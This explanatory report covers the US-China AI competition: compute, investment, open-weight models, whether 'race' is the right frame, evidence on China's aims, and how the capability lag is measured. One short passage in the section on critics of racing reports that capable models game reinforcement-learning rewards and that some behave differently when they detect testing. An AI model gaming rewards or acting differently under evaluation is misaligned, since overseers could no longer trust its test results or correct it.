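# The US-China AI race and why a rival can surprise America in AI development

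## What are the United States and China competing over?

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in artificial intelligence (AI), according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from a research organization that tracks the field. Officials in both countries regard the technology as a source of economic growth and military strength. They compete mainly over general-purpose AI models, which are programs that write text and software, interpret images, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Researchers call the most capable of these models at any given time *frontier models*. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, counts 50 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from third-placed South Korea.

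### Why both governments value AI

The Chinese government wants AI largely as a tool for the rest of the economy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes Chinese leaders as counting on AI to raise productivity in the face of slowing growth and demographic decline. In August 2025 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued an "AI+" initiative with targets for the use of AI in science, industry and public services. The United States also has an economic stake in AI. Stanford HAI estimates that in early 2026 American consumers were already getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it.

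China's military interest in AI predates the current generation of models, and its 2017 national AI plan covered military applications. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defense and attack. A model that sorts a company's documents or recognizes objects in photographs can also help an army analyze intelligence or pick targets. This overlap is one reason Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

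Cyber operations show the overlap most directly, because a model that writes good software can also find and exploit flaws in it. In an October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack needed a single click from the victim.

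Some developers also aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. The commission that published Luong's paper set a higher bar in 2024, requiring systems to surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task." That comes close to what other writers call superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chinese policy documents use a term that translators often render as AGI, but Luong points out that it refers to broadly capable AI, without implying that the AI matches human intelligence. People reading in English can therefore mistake a Chinese plan to use AI in factories and hospitals for a plan to build AGI.

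### How developers build a frontier model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network text broken into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Stanford HAI reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens in runs that can last more than 100 days. In the second stage, post-training, the developer refines the model with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as a correct solution or a program that runs.

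This work needs computing power, or *compute*, which engineers count in arithmetic operations or in chips. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a large training run uses thousands of them in parallel. American laboratories have relied on "scaling laws," the finding that performance improves predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. By Luong's figures for 2025, Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵, roughly 33 times fewer.

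Models also need compute after training. They use some for every answer, and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have made significant gains by letting models use more of it on intermediate steps before giving a final answer. A country's supply of chips therefore limits how large a model its companies can train, how many people can use its models, and how much compute those models can use on each problem.

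Data is the second ingredient. Developers collect public web pages, license or buy private collections, and pay specialist firms for labeled examples. Better data can partly make up for having less of it. Olmo 3.1 Think, an American model with 32 billion parameters, matched the far larger Grok 4 on several tests. Stanford HAI attributes this to the careful removal of duplicates and poor material from Olmo's training data.

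Algorithms, the methods of training and running a model, determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, a ratio called *algorithmic efficiency*. One widely used method, the mixture of experts, divides a network into parts and activates only the most relevant ones for each token. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them for each token. Researchers, the last ingredient, develop these methods, which spread easily through published papers and people who change jobs. Governments try to control chips because they spread less easily.

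### Open and closed weights

A trained model is essentially a very large file of weights. The developer of a *closed* model keeps this file on its own servers and sells access through an app or an interface for other companies' software. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it. Strictly, "open source" also includes the training code and data. Luong notes that most models described as open are only open-weight.

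Leading American laboratories mostly keep their model weights closed to protect expensive trade secrets and earn revenue. Chinese laboratories mostly publish theirs, and Luong leaves open whether they do so because they prefer that strategy or because they lack the chips to compete in other ways. Publishing weights wins users quickly but brings in less money. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Many Chinese developers also sell access to the models they publish. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on October 23, 2026, at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and published the weights on November 4.

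Open release also affects safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open-weight models with spreading power more widely and helping outside researchers study safety, but warns that users can tamper with a model after release. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot refuse a dangerous request or shut an account, as a closed developer can, and it cannot recall the copies.

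### The main developers and their position in December 2026

Three American companies lead the field. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini.

The best-known Chinese developers are varied. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its R1 model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes Qwen, the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University, makes GLM. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Z.ai to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations on it.

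The strongest models on public sale in December 2026 are American, though testers disagree about which is best. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on December 3, using a combined index of many tests. A week earlier, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) had ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on the team's own test of commercially valuable work, such as chip design and finance.

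The best open-weight model is Chinese. According to Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the American frontier, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. SemiAnalysis recounts that the United States led in 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 became the first open model to approach the frontier. The leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models understates their lead.

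### What each country has to work with

The United States has far more money and chips. China's strengths lie in electricity and in the volume of its research.

| Input | United States | China | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| Capital spending by major cloud companies | at least $350 billion | under $40 billion | 2025 | Luong |
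| Share of the world's AI compute | 72% | about 10% | 2022 to October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Data centers of all kinds | 5,427 | 449 | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| AI patents granted | about 15,900 | about 98,000 | 2024 | Stanford HAI |

Commentators most often repeat the investment figures, a ratio of 23 to 1, but these exaggerate the American advantage. They cover only private financing, such as venture capital, for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013, and leave out what large companies spend from their own revenue. The ratio for that spending is about 9 to 1 in the table, and it falls below 4 to 1 if one accepts a Bank of America estimate, which Luong also cites, of up to $98 billion for China in 2025.

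The investment figures also leave out money from the Chinese state. Stanford HAI estimates that government guidance funds, which invest public money for both profit and policy, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Chinese state money narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Even if the funds had invested all $184 billion between 2014 and 2023, that would be about $18 billion a year, and adding that amount to China's total for 2025 would still leave the American total about nine times as large.

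Of the things that directly affect training, chips are where the gap between the two countries is widest. Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents." ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. China's total is uncertain because some of its chips were smuggled in. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in the country. Domestic production adds little so far. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The American position also has a weakness, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

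China has an advantage in electricity. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) lists energy infrastructure among the areas where China leads, and the provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half. Cheap power helps Huawei, which makes up for weaker chips by linking many of them into one system. Chan notes that this system uses power less efficiently than comparable American equipment. Still, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, by Epoch AI's estimate of November 2026.

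Researchers are the hardest input to compare. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, but its data exclude China, so the figure can't be used to compare the two countries. Research output is a partial substitute. China publishes more AI papers than the United States, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited ones in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. The United States has fewer AI patents, but they receive over half of all later citations. Chan reports that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. However, some researchers from China work in American laboratories. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025.

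### Three open questions

One of three main questions in the American debate about this competition is whether "race" is the right word for it. The word implies that both countries are pursuing the same goal by the same route, which is not obvious. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that Washington is focused on building the most advanced models and is missing a second contest over who spreads AI most widely, in which African developers choose models for affordability and access. The United States leads in building models, but Stanford HAI's comparison ranked it 24th in the world for the share of its population using generative AI, at 28.3%.

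Another question is whether the United States can foresee or prevent a rival's advances. Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet a Chinese company has published a model that is about three months behind the best American product. Anyone judging by chips alone would have expected China to be much further behind.

Some Americans say their country regulates AI less than the European Union and China do, and others say that regulating AI at home would give China the lead. Both claims depend on what the rules in each place require of developers and whether those rules have slowed them down.

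## Is it a race, and does China see it as one?

Americans have described AI as a race with China since 2017, but they have disagreed about what the winner would get. Whether China is in the same race depends on which prize they mean.

### How Americans came to speak of a race

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea, traces American fears of losing to China to that year. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the new contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project," referring to the secret American program that built the atomic bomb. He said OpenAI needed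 billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

The idea of an AI race gained official standing in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, published its report. The commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal money for research, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022.

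Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most people who spoke of a race meant AI in general. Afterward, several Biden officials began to think of the goal as AGI. According to Transformer, the belief spread among them that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whichever country built it first would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

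In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, turned these beliefs into a proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. But the USCC's own *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes much broader Chinese aims. It says the government wants to dominate the technologies of the future, including quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, so that China becomes powerful, self-sufficient and immune to American containment. A government could want all of that without trying to build AGI.

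The Trump administration kept the word "race" but changed the goal. *Winning the Race*, the White House's July 2025 plan, opens by declaring the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, then in charge of the administration's AI policy, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's."

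These two versions of the race lead to opposite chip policies. The United States should keep its best chips from China if the prize is AGI, but sell China at least some of them if the prize is market share. Sacks has argued that Chinese AI running on American chips is better than Chinese AI running on Chinese ones.

### What there is to win

An ordinary race has a finish line, and whoever crosses it first keeps the prize. Americans use "race" for at least three AI contests: building AGI or superintelligence first, spreading AI through the economy, and building military AI.

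The contest for AGI comes closest to having a finish line. But AGI is a poor one, because definitions vary and a few researchers argue that it has already arrived. A clearer threshold would be when AI systems do AI research well enough to improve themselves, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems help devise better training methods and chips, developers use these to build stronger systems, and the stronger systems speed up the next round. If the loop ran fast enough, it would produce an "intelligence explosion," and the country where it began might pull away before its rival could respond.

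Whether that country stayed ahead would depend on how the rate of improvement changed. Suppose two countries' systems begin to improve themselves from the same level, three months apart. If capability on some measure doubles every three months, the leader stays twice as capable as the follower. If each doubling takes longer than the one before, this advantage shrinks. But if each takes half as long as the one before, the leader's capability doubles after 3 months, again after 4.5 and again after 5.25, by which time the leader is almost five times as capable as the follower and still pulling away. A short head start leads to dominance only if progress keeps accelerating like this.

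Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that it will. The two American law professors point out that returns usually diminish as a technology matures, and that developers have so far had to multiply their compute for each further gain in performance. They expect chips and electricity to limit even a self-improving system, which would give the follower time to start its own self-improvement loop. Rendall and colleagues also call AI's future course highly uncertain, but they build their argument around the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

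The leader would also have to turn a technical lead into power over a country with nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop every incoming missile. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so a cyberattack could not easily disable them. They add that even a large lead would not last unless the leader used it to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. They argue that anyone who means this by "winning" should say so publicly.

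Economic competition has no finish line. A company can hold an early lead in a market with strong network effects, where each new user makes the product more valuable to the others, but Arbel and Tokson see few such effects in AI. Customers switch between models according to price and convenience, and the leading laboratories change places in the rankings almost monthly. Companies can also build on a rival's ideas. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

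Some technical leads do last. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest details on chips, as fields where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. These leads depend on factories, huge investments and practical knowledge that can't be learned from published papers. By the same reasoning, America's advantage in chips should last longer than its advantage in models.

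Military competition has no finish line either, since armies keep adding capabilities and new weapons eventually spread to other countries that can build them. A temporary lead can still matter a great deal because a war might break out while it lasts. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI systems that do not fully share their users' goals. China is clearly taking part in this contest. Its armed forces have wanted AI for years, as Chan told Congress.

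### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most widely read case for racing in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI would be decisive, that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually realize this, and that "the free world's very survival is at stake." He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues reject his conclusion but call this fear reasonable, because superintelligence would offer enormous powers of coercion and manipulation. To stay ahead, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy capacity. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, data centers and energy, so he profits if others follow his advice, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

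Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of allied countries in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to Transformer's summary, the allies would develop AI quickly while keeping the most important chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. A government that refused would face a military with superior AI. Amodei has warned that if China built powerful AI first, it "could surpass us economically and militarily."

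People outside the AI companies have voiced the same fear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) predicted that America's economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage, and reported that some people thought liberal democracy might disappear too. Beall (2025) told a House committee that superintelligence in hostile hands could destroy electrical grids and create incurable viruses. However, Beall described the race as "humanity against time and our own creation," one that any country could lose for everyone.

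That danger is also part of the case for racing. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," because the leader can pause to make its systems safe without being overtaken. It can then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. A country can pause for six months and still lead only if it is more than six months ahead.

This part of the argument therefore requires the leader to have a long lead and to know how long it is. If American officials believed they were a year ahead and the true figure was three months, a six-month pause for safety would give China the advantage they were trying to deny it. And if they suspected their estimate was wrong, they might never dare to pause.

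### What the critics answer

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race for superintelligence would be dangerous, partly because the United States might lose it and partly because it might cause a war. For instance, one government might see the other's systems entering an intelligence explosion and attack before it was too late. They consider this far from certain, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb the data centers of a nuclear power. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over anyway.

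They worry most that the winner would lose control of what it had built. In reinforcement learning, capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many frontier models can also tell when someone is testing them, and some change their behavior as a result, so good test results are weaker evidence than they seem. A race leaves less time to solve these problems, encourages secrecy, and makes joint safety research harder. If several countries are racing, the least careful one may determine the outcome for all of them.

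Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States would use a lead to work on safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Hegseth's remark about "imperfect alignment" supports this doubt. They ask why China would wait quietly while its rival built a decisive weapon, and what would stop an American leader from using superintelligence to become a dictator.

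Two prominent advocates of competing with China came to share some of these doubts. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War." Two months later he joined Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, in arguing against a Manhattan Project for AGI. They wrote that such a project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (quoted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*). They thought China would be more likely to retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack.

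Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, makes a different objection, that China has not entered the race Americans describe. He calls the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." He thinks some of them believe it and others find it useful, including companies that cite China when they oppose regulation. In 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded in The Wire China that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

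Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story a "dangerous fiction" because it could be self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States wanted superintelligence to dominate them, they would have a reason to build it first. There is some evidence that American rhetoric already has effects in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

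Much of this criticism comes from a small group of connected writers. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues quote him for their claim about who promotes the story. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently. Arbel and Tokson reach a similar conclusion using different arguments, based on the economics of AI and the history of weapons.

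Xiao makes a Chinese version of the criticism in *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao objects that talk of a race hides how much AI research still crosses borders, puts speed ahead of safety, and leads each government to see the other's precautions as hostile. When trust is low, one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for an attack. Xiao accepts that the two countries will compete but wants them to also cooperate on risks. The essay helps assess whether racing is wise, but it offers no evidence about what Chinese leaders plan, so it can't establish whether China is racing.

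The critics disagree about how much a country would gain by winning. Arbel and Tokson expect most advantages from AI to be modest and temporary. They make an exception for superintelligence, whose strategic advantages they call "potentially enormous," but say that nobody yet knows how to build it safely. Rendall and colleagues accept that the first country to build it might dominate the others, which is why they fear a race so much. But if they are right, Aschenbrenner's fear of coming second is also reasonable. The argument for racing then depends heavily on whether China is trying to build superintelligence first.

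### The evidence on China's aims

The Chinese government certainly competes in AI, and in 2017 it set a target date for leading the world. But it seems to want to lead in using AI. Chan testified that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI," and that both the 2017 plan and the "AI Plus" (AI+) initiative aim to apply AI across the economy. According to Transformer, the AI Plus document does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which many countries used without any one of them winning.

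The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions AGI. It promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence," which commits the government to very little. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, thinks the plan continues earlier policy. He says Party leaders ask what a technology can do for their economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

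Spending also suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had raised around $2 billion when Transformer published its article, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. The Chinese state has not gathered the country's scarce chips into one large project, which it would probably have to do to pursue AGI by the American method. Chan calls one Chinese program "Manhattan Project-like", but its purpose is to make the country self-sufficient in semiconductors.

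China is also investing in robots. Chan reports that a new $138 billion state investment fund has "embodied AI," meaning AI that acts in the physical world, as a key target. Some leading Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, believe that a system needs a body to reach general intelligence, so they see robots as a way to AGI. American analysts usually count this investment as practical industrial policy, and someone who watches only for giant data centers could miss an advance toward AGI in robotics. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, an older study from Georgetown University, cautions that advances in AI may take forms that people do not recognize as intelligence.

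Statements by Chinese companies are the main evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Alibaba went further in 2025 and publicly embraced superintelligence, according to an NBC News report. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) describes that report as a challenge to the view that China cares only about practical uses. By November 2026, Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training," and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea." jacquesthibs reports both remarks in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, and has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

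Executives everywhere make grand claims to attract investors and staff, so talk of AGI alone is weak evidence. But a Chinese company has now named self-training as an aim for its next product. That aim is more specific, and it is a step toward the loop that could turn a short lead into a decisive one.

Chinese officials and state media also spoke about superintelligence more often in 2026, mostly as a danger. In February, the state newspaper China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) argued for slow development because a superintelligent system might act in ways that humans could neither understand nor control. According to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026), the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in September that listed a threat to the security of the political regime among six main risks of AI. The Straits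 Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers were warning about.

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published a warning that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy.

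The *Qiushi* article did not call for slower development, however, and in September Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown, as Rao reports. The government regarded the warnings from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering," according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Xi Jinping had appeared in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, which Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took as a sign that AI was becoming a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. Officials have also been careful about words. When the White House wrote "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in its summary of a state visit, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson did not adopt the term but said China respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use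 for artificial intelligence* (2026).

China's government seems to compete hard in industry, chips and military technology, but it has no visible program to reach AGI first. A group of Chinese companies do seem to want AGI, but they work with much less money than their American rivals. The conclusion about the government is less certain than it was in 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote then that most of China's influential policy advisers did not believe AGI was imminent, and Rendall and colleagues published their paper a month before the *Qiushi* article. A government that expects an intelligence explosion has more reason to want one under its own control than a government that thinks of AI as a technology like electricity.

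### What public documents cannot show

Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously acting, "at any rate in public," as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and a Chinese version might be too. But anyone can claim that a secret program exists. Altman did in 2017, and nine years later Ó hÉigeartaigh and other researchers still see no sign of one.

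Officials drew up AI Plus to tell ministries and provinces how to use AI, so they would have had little reason to mention AGI even if China's leaders wanted it. Public warnings about superintelligence are also hard to interpret, because they may reflect real fear, a wish to appear responsible abroad, or a factional dispute that outsiders cannot see.

China's spending is better evidence of its goals than its statements are, but it does not show whether China is limited by what it wants or by what it can afford. Chan attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption both to its companies' lack of chips and capital and to its government's other priorities. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths, such as its factories and specialized data. A country with no interest in AGI would behave much like one that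 wanted AGI but could not buy enough chips. If China had more chips, outsiders might learn which description was right.

American documents are an equally poor guide to American behavior. The White House declared a race for global dominance in its July 2025 plan, yet the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on AI chips and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues conclude that Washington has not consistently raced either. An analyst in Beijing who relied only on the plan would have overestimated how hard the American government was racing.

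### Catching up without a plan

Even if Chinese leaders don't want to build AGI first, Chinese developers could still come close to building it. In the US, private companies set out to build AGI, and the government began to treat it as a strategic goal only after ChatGPT. Chinese companies could do the same while their government focuses mainly on using AI in factories and hospitals. General-purpose models serve both aims, since a model that writes software for a factory can also write software for AI research.

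A follower also learns from the leader, even without meaning to race. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had built the model, but the release proved to competitors who had been unsure about the approach that it worked and was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson infer from cases like this that when a leader speeds up, its rivals often do too.

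China could also decide to race later, and its semiconductor policy is a precedent. The government announced ambitious goals for the industry in 2014, but according to Chan, it took American restrictions to put that effort into "high gear." The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and the Biden administration added more controls in 2022 and 2023. Chinese leaders responded by trying to build almost the entire supply chain at home.

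They could make a similar decision about AGI. They already have ambitious companies, skilled researchers and a line about it in the five-year plan. They might decide after an American breakthrough, or because they change their minds about what AI can do. Americans who relied on Chinese public documents might learn of the decision only after the work had begun.

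## How far behind is China, and why do the estimates disagree?

Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese AI from six weeks to a year behind American AI. The difference matters most to people who want the United States to use its lead to pause for safety. Analysts disagree partly because they use different tests and convert scores into months in different ways. Most can also count only the models that companies have released.

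### Two ways to count the months

The usual measure is the *backward-looking lag*, the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and Epoch AI gives it 145.05 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. No American model had exactly that score, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come close in March 2025 with 144.03, and OpenAI's o3 passed it on April 16 with 146.76. Moonshot was therefore 6.7 months behind counting from o3, or 7.4 months counting from Gemini. Epoch's margin of error for the Chinese model, 142.8 to 147.0, includes both American scores, so the true lag could be shorter than 6.7 months or longer than 7.4.

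Irregular releases also make the measured lag fluctuate. It grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly. An analyst who measures it on the day of a Chinese release will get a smaller figure than one who measured it the day before, although Chinese research has hardly changed overnight.

One solution is to draw a smooth trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this method but admits it hides breaks in the trend. If a Chinese developer made a breakthrough, the trend line would be slow to show it.

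The *forward-looking lag* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. It is a forecast, so it depends on assumptions about future chips, staff and methods. If the leader is D points ahead and gains a steady g points a year while the follower gains a steady h, the backward-looking lag is D/g years and the forward-looking lag is D/h years. For example, if the leader is 10 points ahead and gains 20 a year while the follower gains 10, the leader passed the follower's present level six months ago, but the follower will need a year to reach the leader's.

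The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if both countries improve at the same rate. Most published figures are backward-looking, because analysts can calculate them from past releases. Someone who wants to know how long an American advantage will last needs the forward-looking lag.

### How analysts combine many tests

AI researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A simple average of benchmark scores is a poor guide to ability, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI and the US government both use a method called item response theory. Psychologists developed it to compare students who answer exam questions of varying difficulty. It gives the chance that a model solves a task as

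P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. The larger a is, the faster that chance rises with ability, so when a is large, models slightly below the task's difficulty nearly always fail and models slightly above it nearly always succeed. A computer then finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the observed results.

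Epoch treats each benchmark as one item, so *b* is the ability a model needs to score 50% on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, treats each task as an item. When it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a simpler version of the formula that leaves out *a*, so it assumed that every task separates stronger models from weaker ones equally sharply.

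On CAISI's scale, a difference of 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves half the tasks has odds of 1. A model 200 points behind it has odds lower by a factor of 10^(200/400), or about 3.16. Its odds are about 0.316, so it would solve 0.316/1.316, or about 24%, of the tasks. A model 400 points behind would solve about 9%.

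By Epoch's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This is the longest consistent record available, but an average over several years is a weak guide to the gap in any particular month. The index also gives each model a single ability score, so a model that is excellent at coding and poor at hacking gets a score in between, which describes neither skill well.

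### Why percentages mislead

Many news reports give the gap as a percentage. The best-known figure comes from Stanford's AI Index, which put the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Futurism connects this figure with scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings, and a 400-point difference means tenfold odds, as on CAISI's scale.

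If the top American rating was about 1,500, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, which means users would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any prediction about who wins a vote, but the same 40-point lead would then be only 1.6%.

In a separate estimate, Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors, put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to about 3% by October.

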